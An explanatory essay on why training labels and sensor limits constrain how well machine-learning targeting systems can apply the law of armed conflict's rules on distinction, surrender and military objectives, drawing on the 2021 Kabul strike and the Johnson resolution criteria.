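# Labelling and measurement limits in training data for autonomous weapon targeting

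## What an autonomous weapon must distinguish, and how it learns to

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Older systems follow fixed rules. For example, a radar measures the speed and course of an approaching object, and a gun fires if both fall within limits that engineers have set. With machine learning, the software instead derives its rules from a large collection of recorded examples. Each example has a label, such as "tank" or "lorry", which is the answer the software should reproduce.

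The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. A weapon that learned its targets from examples can make these distinctions only as far as the examples contain them. But the distinctions often depend on facts that no camera or radar measures, such as whether a man belongs to an armed force.

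### Autonomous weapons and decision support

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon system, but the main definitions are similar. The legal scholar Aurel Sari compares them in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The United States Department of Defense defines it as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, uses nearly the same words. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* also explains that readings of heat, shape, movement and the like trigger the strike, so the user does not know beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

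The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun has tracked and fired on incoming missiles without operator input since 1980. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off, but Sari excludes them because a mine only reacts and does not choose between possible targets.

Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Their forum is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening, even if a person has set the target's parameters. A June 2026 draft, quoted by Sari, excludes a system when the people planning the attack determine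 the specific target or group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript of the GGE's discussions, a particular formation that the planners have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack does not, so a weapon used that way still falls under the definition.

In September 2026 the convention's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The text characterizes these weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Tests of a learned system would have to establish these properties. In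 November the states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but does not apply force itself; people then decide whether to attack. For example, Project Maven, a US military programme, uses computer vision to mark objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets.

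The same machine can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and a decision support system in another. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Both modes use the same sensors and software, so any mistakes in how the software classifies what the sensors detect are common to both.

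If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. With decision support, a person must first accept the wrong output and act on it. That person may know things missing from the sensor data, which is a real safeguard, but automation bias weakens it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and Blanchard and Bruun count it among the main risks of decision support. A bad label can therefore cause harm through either kind of system.

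### The target profile

A target profile is the set of sensed features that a weapon uses to identify a target. People choose the category of target in advance, and the machine matches what it senses against the profile. The Israeli Harpy is a simple example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Its operators launch it into a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions and compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures. When an emission matches, the Harpy attacks the source without a person confirming the match.

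Sari places such weapons between two extremes. At one extreme, a homing missile that a crew fires at one preselected radar may refine its aim but does not select a target. At the other, a weapon would run the whole targeting process alone, from finding possible targets to checking the intelligence behind them and approving them. Sari considers this unrealistic in a deployed weapon for now, because on-board computing is limited and judging a source's reliability is hard to automate. In the systems of practical interest, commanders and engineers fix the target category before launch, and the weapon finds members of that category afterwards.

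Under this division, the profile expresses a human legal judgement as a technical criterion. According to the ICRC, the weapon's performance then depends on whether the profile satisfies the legal definition of a target, how accurately the sensor detects the features, how reliably the software triggers the strike, and how accurately the strike lands. If the profile covers the wrong things, better sensors and aim will not correct that.

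How well a target profile can work depends on the category of target. The ICRC considers a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine unlikely to strike a merchant ship. It sees a high risk that a weapon meant for the repurposed utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive would strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. These examples rest on reasoning, not trials, and the ICRC uses them to support restrictions it wants states to adopt. The reasoning is still hard to fault, because civilians use the same kinds of trucks as soldiers but don't use military submarines.

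In a weapon like the Harpy, the profile is a library whose entries an engineer can inspect one by one. With machine learning, people name a category, such as tanks, and supply labelled examples, but the training procedure determines which features identify it. Much of what a written profile specified therefore depends on the labels.

### What the law requires an attacker to tell apart

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. Some military powers, including the United States, have not ratified it, but for most of the provisions relevant here the ICRC cites parallel rules of customary law, which bind all states.

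Under Article 43, members of a warring party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and the enemy may attack them. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to a few related groups listed in the Third Geneva Convention. Because this definition only says who is not a civilian, civilians need not have anything in common that a machine's sensors could detect.

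Two further rules qualify this division, and both depend on time. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires on a patrol may be attacked while he is shooting, although he remains a civilian. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They keep this protection as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier can therefore change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds, with no change in his uniform.

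Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars generally meet the first condition by nature. A hill may meet it by location, and a hotel where troops are sleeping may meet it by use. Purpose means intended future use, as with a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

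The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only during that use. A photograph taken on the day of the transport might be indistinguishable from one taken the following week, but the correct legal classification would differ.

The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt must presume that objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are not contributing to military action. Neither article gives a figure for how much doubt is enough. The ICRC refers to assessing whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, and says such assessments cannot be reduced to numerical values in a target profile.

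Finally, Article 57(2)(a)(i) obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are lawful targets. Sari stresses that this duty applies to the specific person or object under attack, not to a category. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When a weapon searches for members of a category, nobody has identified the specific target at the time of launch. The evidence that the target belongs to the category comes from the machine's own classification, so verification depends heavily on how the machine learned to classify.

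### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. Most image classifiers learn to do this from examples with known answers, a method called supervised learning. Suppose developers want to sort photographs of vehicles into "military" and "civilian". All figures in this example are invented.

The developers collect 10,000 photographs, which the computer represents as grids of numbers for brightness and colour. People then look at each photograph and label it "military" or "civilian". The developers set aside 2,000 of the labelled photographs and use the other 8,000 for fitting.

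Fitting is a calculation. The classifier is a mathematical function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For a photograph x it produces a score between 0 and 1, where a high score stands for "military". A second function, the loss, measures how far the score lies from the label y, with 1 for "military" and 0 for "civilian". The software adjusts θ step by step to make the average loss over the n training photographs as small as it can:

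minimize over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The formula contains only photographs and labels. It does not include the ground truth, which is the actual state of affairs that a label is supposed to record. If an annotator labelled an army lorry "civilian", the calculation adjusts the parameters towards "civilian" for that photograph, as it would for a correct label.

Finally, the developers test the fitted classifier on the 2,000 photographs they held back, because a classifier can do well on its training examples by memorizing them. They choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which a score counts as "military". Suppose 400 of the held-back photographs are labelled "military" and 1,600 are labelled "civilian". The classifier marks 380 of the 400 as military, and also 32 of the 1,600.

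Those 32 are false positives, because the classifier reported a military vehicle where there was none. The 20 military vehicles it missed are false negatives. The false positive rate is 32 out of 1,600, or 2 per cent, and the false negative rate is 20 out of 400, or 5 per cent. The classifier agrees with the labels on 97.4 per cent of the photographs. In a weapon, a false positive can mean an attack on a civilian, while a false negative can leave a lawful target free to kill the attacker's own soldiers. A higher threshold generally reduces false positives and adds false negatives. The presumption of civilian status is a reason to set the threshold high, but there is no legally specified value.

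These rates measure agreement with the labels, which may differ from the facts depending on what the annotators could see. The intended property is the fact that ought to decide the case, here military use at the moment of the photograph. The annotators cannot observe it, so they rely on proxies, which are observable features that stand in for the intended property. Their proxies are the type of vehicle and its paint, which work well for tanks, since hardly anyone outside the military drives them, but may work poorly for utility trucks.

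Suppose that 100 of the 400 test photographs labelled "military" show trucks that had already gone back to civilian owners, and that the classifier marks 95 of them as military. The test counts these 95 as correct, but they are actually false positives, which brings the total to 127 out of 1,700 civilian vehicles. The actual false-positive rate is about 7.5 per cent, while the measured rate is still 2 per cent. Testing on held-back photographs does not reveal the error, because their labels are based on the same proxy as the training labels.

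A classifier learns to reproduce labels. If the labels do not record the legally relevant fact, what does that mean for the weapon and for anyone who has to judge it?

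## Properties that a sensor does not record: status, role, intent and use

An annotator may mislabel a truck because the photograph is blurred. A sharper camera would prevent that error, but it would not show that a truck has returned to its civilian owner after military use, because only the driver and the purpose have changed.

Sensors do not record several of the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful, including a person's function in an organization, the destination of a load, a commander's plans and the effects of an attack that has not yet happened. An analyst may be able to establish these facts from intercepted calls, informants, captured documents or long observation, but sometimes no record of them exists. Surrender and wounds differ because a camera can sometimes capture them.

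### Membership of an armed force or group

A camera can be used to identify members of a regular army fairly well, because the state marks its soldiers with uniforms, insignia and equipment. But the state decides who belongs to its forces under its own law, and the uniform is only a sign of that membership. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) explains that soldiers regain civilian protection when they leave active duty and return to civilian life. The evidence for a discharge is in personnel files.

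Melzer wrote the guidance for the ICRC after five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. It gives the ICRC's interpretation of the law and does not bind governments. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the guidance with the approach in the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Two annotators who know every fact of a case may still label it differently if their governments interpret the law differently.

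Membership is harder to determine in irregular armed groups. Many have no uniforms, identity cards or formal act of joining, and people may have ties to a group through family, clan or compulsion. Melzer therefore determines membership by what a person does for the group. A member is someone with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists have no such role, and neither do people who smuggle or repair weapons outside specific operations. They remain civilians even if they accompany the fighters.

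If an armed group has recruited, trained and equipped a man to fight for it continuously, he can have that function and count as a member before his first hostile act. Another man who went through basic training and then returned to civilian life is a civilian until the group calls him back. A recording of the two men walking down the same street would show no relevant difference.

Melzer accepts uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons and conduct, such as repeated attacks on behalf of an armed group, as evidence that a person has a continuous combat function in that group. An image may show signs and weapons, but establishing that someone attacked repeatedly requires a record that follows the same identified person over time. An analyst would usually also need intercepts, informants or documents to connect the attacks with a group. Melzer rejects family ties and abstract affiliation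 as criteria because they are prone to error and abuse.

To count as part of a state's armed forces in a war between states, an irregular group must also fight on that state's behalf and with its agreement, which may be tacit. Otherwise its fighters are civilians under the law of that war, although they may be party to a separate conflict with its own rules. Two militias with the same rifles and trucks could therefore differ in status because only one has a government's agreement to fight on its behalf.

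### Direct participation in hostilities

Melzer proposes that a civilian's act must pass three tests to count as direct participation in hostilities: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

To reach the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not occur, and the act need not be violent. The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, so that she could indicate their position to the attacking forces. They judged her act by how important her information was for carrying out the attack, which a camera recording her looking into the building would not show.

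Direct causation means that the act causes the harm in one causal step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does. Melzer gives the example of a civilian who drives an ammunition truck. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he delivers to an active firing position at the front, but not if he drives from a factory to a port for onward shipment to a storehouse. The truck is a military objective on both trips. On the way to the port, however, the driver keeps his protection, and anyone planning to attack the truck must weigh his probable death against the military advantage. The label "military" on a photograph of the truck during that trip would be correct for the vehicle but not for the driver.

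The same difficulty arises with civilians who load bombs onto an aircraft. They take a direct part in hostilities if the bombs are for a specific attack, even if the attack is not until the next day and the crew has not chosen a target, but not if the aircraft is taking the bombs to another storehouse for unspecified later use. Sensors measure distance and timing well, but these are only indications of direct participation. People who bring food to soldiers in the middle of a battle are not taking a direct part, whereas someone who plants a mine causes harm directly even if it explodes long after he has left.

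An act has a belligerent nexus only if its purpose is to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Refugees who block a road as they flee may delay an army, but their act lacks this nexus because they are not trying to cause the delay. If civilians block the same road to help insurgents withdraw, the act has a belligerent nexus. Villagers who shoot at marauding soldiers to stop a rape or a murder are defending themselves and are not participating in hostilities.

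Melzer treats this purpose as an objective feature of the act, separate from what each participant thinks or wants. He does so because the experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during military operations. Attackers should instead infer the purpose from verifiable circumstances. That makes the test easier to apply, but many of those circumstances are still not visible in the image. To tell the two roadblocks apart, an analyst would want to know where the insurgents are, which way they are moving and whether anyone has told the crowd to stay.

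If a video shows a man ambushing a patrol with a machine gun, an annotator can usually identify participation in hostilities from the video alone. Carrying, watching and driving are harder to label because they look like everyday work.

Participation also ends when a civilian physically separates from the operation, for instance by hiding the weapon and resuming other activities, and the civilian then regains protection. According to Melzer, even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. A label such as "known participant" would therefore record past conduct, although legal protection depends on what the person is doing now.

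### Use, purpose and expected advantage

The present use of a building is sometimes visible, as when a drone films soldiers carrying crates into a school in daylight. If the soldiers arrived at night, or the drone comes a day later, the image shows only a school. An analyst would then look to intercepted radio traffic or reports from residents, and would also have to find out whether the soldiers have left. A quiet building is weak evidence either way.

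Purpose, meaning intended future use, leaves fewer traces. A bridge that enemy forces plan to cross looks like any other bridge. Evidence of the plan may exist in orders, conversations and the movements of units many kilometres away, but there is no plan to discover until the enemy commander has decided.

Expected military advantage depends on the attacker's situation as well as on the target. Destroying a bridge may offer a definite advantage on Monday, when an enemy brigade needs to cross it, and none on Wednesday, after the brigade has crossed. A staff officer would judge the advantage from the plan of operations, the position of both armies and the other routes open to the enemy. The officer has to compare what will happen if the attack goes ahead with what will happen if it does not. Only one of these happens, so even a complete record of the war would not give annotators a ground truth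 for labelling military advantage.

The table applies this to a range of cases, from a tank to a farmer who carries ammunition under threat.

| Case | Fact that matters | What an analyst would draw on | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Military nature | Hull, turret, gun | Mostly in the image |
| Soldier in uniform | Membership of the armed forces | Uniform and insignia; discharge papers | Mostly in the image; discharge in other records |
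| Fighter in everyday clothes | Continuous combat function | Repeated conduct, intercepts, informants, captured documents | Other records, if any exist |
| Requisitioned civilian lorry | Present military use | Visible load or passengers; requisition orders | In the image only if the load shows; otherwise in other records |
| School that may house troops | Present military use | People entering and leaving, radio traffic, residents' reports | Partly in the image, partly in other records |
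| Civilian driving an ammunition truck | Link to a specific military operation | Route followed to its end; delivery orders | In a long recording or in other records |
| Bridge on a possible enemy route | Intended future use | Enemy orders, intercepts, movements of distant units | Other records; nowhere if the enemy has not decided |
| Proposed attack on that bridge | Expected military advantage | Plan of operations, positions of both armies, other routes | Indications in other records; the comparison itself nowhere |
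| Farmer carrying ammunition under threat | Contents, destination, the farmer's knowledge and freedom to act | Inspection of the load, route, testimony, intercepts | Destination perhaps in a long recording; knowledge and threat often nowhere |

The threat against the farmer usually does not settle whether he keeps his protection. Melzer holds that civilians may lose protection even if someone forces them to take a direct part in hostilities. He makes exceptions for people who are totally unaware of the role they are playing and for people who have lost all physical freedom of action. The answer therefore depends on facts that an image of a man carrying sacks does not show: what is in the sacks, where he is taking them, whether he knows what they contain and how complete the coercion is.

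### Civilians as a class without common features

A classifier can learn to recognise tanks from labelled pictures because tanks share visible features such as tracks, a turret and a gun. The law defines civilians only by exclusion, so the class has no common visible features and includes surgeons, shepherds, hunters with rifles and teenagers in camouflage jackets.

Developers can collect pictures of only some kinds of civilian. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores separate these civilians from the military examples. The classifier also scores people who resemble neither group, but no training example shows what those scores should be. A hunter may score as a fighter, for example, if every rifle in the training pictures belonged to a soldier.

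Because the civilian class is so open-ended, the law presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. Developers could imitate this by training the software to recognize only the military class and to treat everyone else as civilian. This is sensible when the military class has distinctive features, as tanks do and, to a fair extent, uniformed soldiers. Irregular fighters in everyday clothes may have none, so a recording of a fighter can be the same as a recording of a civilian.

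No training method can teach a classifier to separate civilians from participants whose sensor recordings are identical. In an invented set of 1,000 recordings, men in ordinary clothes load crates into pickup trucks, and everything the sensor measures is the same in each recording. In 50 of them the man is supplying a firing position, and in the other 950 he is stocking a shop or moving house. The classifier must give all 1,000 the same score, so a threshold below that score marks 950 protected civilians as targets, and a threshold above it misses the 50 participants.

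In general, if a share p of such indistinguishable cases is military, the lowest possible error rate is

min(p, 1 − p)

The lowest possible error rate here is 5 per cent, and the classifier achieves it only by never marking anyone as a target. Neither more recordings of the same kind nor a larger model would lower this limit. A better sensor would help only if it detected something that differs between the cases, such as writing on the crates.

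### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours and then destroyed it with a missile. The strike involved no autonomous weapon, and the people who made the decisions had much more information than a single weapon would normally have.

Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and well over a hundred Afghan civilians, and the Americans expected another. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some agreed with what the drones observed and some conflicted with it. A recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla in its next attack. As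 many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to the group.

At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. Late in the morning, three men unloaded bags and jugs from the car at another compound, at about the time US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot with items that the observers took for explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a third compound, about three kilometres from the airport. A man whom the observers took for a co-conspirator walked up to it, and the missile hit two minutes later.

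Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, then led a review that included interviews with 29 people. Its one-page public summary, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), concludes that the vehicle, its occupant and its contents posed no risk to US forces. The strike killed three men and seven children, all civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US-based aid organization, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents the organization. The men had unloaded the jugs at a compound that included one of the aid organization's offices. The Intercept (2021) notes that the suspicious bag was a laptop bag. Reporters who later retraced Ahmadi's day found that he had been loading containers of water to take home.

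At first the explosion seemed to confirm the suspicion, because it was much larger than the missile alone should have caused. The same day a Central Command spokesman said secondary explosions indicated "a substantial amount of explosive material", according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Analysts later concluded that gas from a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause, although they could not rule out a small amount of explosive. Anyone labelling the footage on the evening of the strike might well have written "car carrying explosives" and cited the fireball as proof. Central Command acknowledged its mistake 19 days later.

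Said told reporters, in remarks quoted by Janes, that he had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but that its correlation with "that house, and that car" had probably broken down. In September, McKenzie had said that the first compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that rockets were launched from it the next day. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so even after months of official inquiry, an annotator would lack a settled answer about how people were using that building.

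The strike team also missed a child who was visible in the compound in video from two minutes before the launch, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. A more attentive observer or reliable software for detecting people might have caught this, but the software could not have determined Ahmadi's employer or intentions from the video.

Said's review attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. An automated system could learn the same association from biased labels, even if it has no fears or expectations of its own. Removing the bias would not reveal what was in the jugs. Without the prior suspicion, the observers had only some bags, some containers and a very common car, which were poor grounds for any conclusion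 about a bomb.

The review also found no violation of the law of war, which implies that people can decide lawfully on the information they have and still be wrong about the facts. Annotators who use such a decision as a label copy the error into the training data.

Outsiders can check these findings only in part. Said's full report is classified. The 66 pages of Central Command's own investigation released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit contain redactions, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). Said warned against generalizing from a strike carried out under such time pressure, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* questions whether it was so exceptional. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes another strike that killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, alongside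 his sheep. A US official later said that the military was no longer confident it had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such errors happen.

### What context, tracking and combined intelligence can add

Longer observation can supply some of what a single image lacks. Following an ammunition truck shows whether it goes to the front or to the port. If a civilian puts away a rifle and returns to the fields, that is evidence that their participation in hostilities has ended. Intercepted communications and informants may reveal a person's function in a group, which even long video may not show.

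Melzer reports a similar distinction from the expert meetings. Forces responding to an attack often have little intelligence and must rely on what they can see people doing, so their response should generally last only as long as the hostile acts. If solid intelligence has established a person's function in an armed group, forces may also attack that person when they are not fighting. The experts therefore assumed that people can sometimes establish membership reliably, given enough time and good sources.

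The team in Kabul had drones, eight hours of tracking and dozens of reports, but McKenzie said it lacked the time to build up a "pattern of life", a record of someone's routine over a longer period. He expected later strikes to meet a higher standard. More time may well have helped, since a few days of observation might have revealed an aid worker's normal routine. But the tracking did not correct the mistake, because the observers interpreted the new stops and passengers to fit the suspicion they already had.

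Sari divides target verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target legally and individuating it, which means establishing exactly which person or object is the target. According to Said, the intelligence in Kabul may have been sound and the individuation failed. Staff at a headquarters can return to their sources and check whether a report concerns the particular car they are watching. An autonomous weapon would have limited on-board computing and would mainly match objects against its target profile.

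A weapon that has only its own sensors must therefore be given the combined intelligence before launch, as a target profile. Suppose that staff in Kabul had specified a white Corolla that stops at a suspect compound and is then loaded with heavy containers. Ahmadi's car would have matched. Even if the sensors had detected every feature correctly, the match would have given no independent evidence of explosives.

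Information gathered before launch can also go out of date. An army may return a lorry, or a fighter may leave a group for good. Melzer notes that such a departure need not be public and may be evident only from the person's lasting distance from the group and return to civilian life. Headquarters might learn of it from an informant, but a weapon already circling overhead would not have that information. A data link could supply it, but the weapon would then depend on headquarters for the information and on the link to deliver it in time.

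*Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) argues for a legal obligation to identify targets positively and discusses the capacity to put data in context as a legal requirement. A weapon with only its own sensors would struggle to meet such standards against people in everyday clothes. It would be more likely to meet them against missiles and military aircraft, because the visible or measurable features of these objects largely establish whether they are lawful targets. Sari notes that automated systems have so far mainly engaged targets of this kind, in places with few civilians.

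## Properties that are visible only some of the time: surrender, wounds, emblems, weapons and age

A camera can record raised hands, a bandaged leg, a red cross on a roof or a rifle, but not a fighter's role in a group or a commander's plan. It may miss the visible signs if it is too far away or on the wrong side, and some of them last only a few seconds. Even a clear picture can mislead, because a man with his hands up may intend to go on fighting and a man with no visible wound may be dying.

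### Resolution and the Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, compared how well observers could make out military targets through an imaging device with how well they could make out patterns of dark and light bars. He measured detail in line pairs, or cycles, each consisting of one dark bar and the light bar beside it. A device that can just separate eight bars across a tank resolves four line pairs.

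*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the number of line pairs across the target at which a group of observers succeeds half the time. A digital image needs at least two pixels for each line pair, one dark and one light, so doubling Johnson's figures gives the minimum number of pixels across the target.

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels, at least | What the observer can report | What remains open |
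|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2 | Something of military interest is there | What it is |
| Orientation | 1.4 | 3 | Which way it points | What it is |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8 | It is a tank and not a jeep | Which model, and whose |
| Identification | 6.4 | 13 | It is a particular model of tank | Whose it is, and whether the crew is surrendering |

These are rough averages, and the identification figure has a margin of 1.5 line pairs either way. Pixels also rarely line up with the bars. One researcher in 1978 counted three scan lines for each line pair, which would raise the identification figure to about 19 scan lines.

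Success half the time is a low standard. A formula that Johnson and a colleague published in 1974 gives the chance of success P for other levels of detail:

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N₅₀)

N is the number of line pairs that the device resolves across the target, and N₅₀ is the number from the table. Observers with unlimited time succeed in about 11 per cent of cases if N is half of N₅₀, and in about 94 per cent if N is twice N₅₀. For identification, the higher rate requires at least 26 pixels across the target.

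Even then, "identification" only means naming the model. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so an observer who is certain of the model may not know whose it is. Recognising a person leaves even more unknown. If 13 pixels cover a man half a metre wide, each pixel covers almost 4 centimetres and his hand is about three pixels across. An observer might clearly see a man but be unable to tell whether his hand is empty.

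Newer models have replaced the criteria. The US Army's ACQUIRE model of 1990 measures the target in two dimensions, with slightly different thresholds. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, then identified a more basic flaw. Johnson's method considers only the finest bars that an observer can separate, so two cameras with the same limit get the same score even if one of them blurs all the coarser detail. Their Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric instead adds up the visible contrast over all levels of detail:

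V = (s/R) × ∫ √( C / CTF(ξ) ) dξ

Here, s is the square root of the target's area, R is its distance and C is its contrast with the background. CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast that an observer using the camera can see at the level of detail ξ. A larger V means a better chance of success. For recognition and identification, one Johnson cycle corresponds to about 2.7 TTP cycles, according to *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*.

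The new metric has no standard thresholds, so researchers have to measure them for each combination of camera, scene and set of targets. There is therefore no general minimum number of pixels for recognizing a surrendering soldier. Background alone makes a large difference. In a 1983 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one.

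All these figures are for human observers, and software may need more or fewer pixels. They still matter for machine learning because people label the training examples and can only guess at what they cannot make out.

### Surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can reliably tell a tank from a civilian lorry. He argues that it might still attack a crew that has surrendered, because finding a soldier in a picture is easier than telling what the soldier is doing. The weapon would have to detect that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. Sparrow expected this to remain difficult for decades, partly because computers in 2015 still had difficulty recognizing objects reliably while moving. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so this part of his argument is weaker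 today.

Sparrow's second argument depends less on technology. The signs of surrender differ between countries and types of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share them. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out onto the tank or stands beside it. A submarine crew may surface and fly a white flag, or announce its surrender by underwater telephone. Ships use flags and lights, while aircraft in combat with each other have no widely accepted signal. Sparrow thinks machines could plausibly learn the conventions for tanks and ships. He expects them to do worst against infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle.

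Because the signs vary, Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing an intention. The soldier must intend to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and to show this so plainly that overlooking it would be unreasonable. A classifier trained on pictures of raised hands would learn to detect a posture, which is only a proxy for that intention. A soldier may raise his arms to climb a wall, and one who is trying to surrender may be unable to raise a shattered arm.

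Feigned surrender makes labels even harder to assign. The law forbids it as perfidy, the abuse of legal protection to deceive an enemy, and Sparrow accepts that attackers may fire if they can reasonably conclude that a surrender is a trick. But a false surrender can look the same as a genuine one until the person reaches for a weapon. An annotator would therefore need to know what happened afterwards, and if the attacker fired at once, nobody may ever learn what the person intended.

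Later events can also mislead an annotator about whether a surrender was sincere. Sparrow points out that a drone cannot take prisoners. A soldier may surrender to it sincerely, wait a reasonable time for enemy troops who never come, and then lawfully return to the fight. An annotator who saw only the beginning and end might label the surrender as feigned.

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. These cases show that a soldier can communicate surrender through a camera, but they are weak evidence that software could recognize it, because human operators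 watched the video and could respond with instructions.

Sparrow distinguishes three possible standards for how reliable a machine would have to be: as reliable as soldiers actually are, as reliable as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfect. The first is the lowest, because some soldiers are careless or do not try. But to apply it, a tester would have to know how often soldiers overlook a surrender, and armies are unlikely to have good records of that. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) acknowledges that autonomous weapons have real limitations but still presents them as a step towards less brutal warfare. Supporting that view in the case of surrender would require comparing machines with soldiers, which depends on the same records.

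The problem also depends on how long a weapon operates after launch. A crew that fires a fast missile at a vehicle it is watching can check for surrender just before firing. Sparrow compares this to a torpedo, which may run for as long as forty minutes. He regards the destruction of a target that surrenders during the run as a tragedy and not a crime. If a drone searches a wide area for hours, only the drone itself could notice a surrender.

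Labelled examples seem very scarce. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting online drone videos of wounded and surrendering people and training a classifier on them, but it reports no finished dataset or test results. Such videos would probably be a skewed sample, since armies have reasons to publish successful captures and to withhold recordings of surrenders that their forces ignored. Actors could stage more examples, but these would not show how exhausted or terrified people behave under fire.

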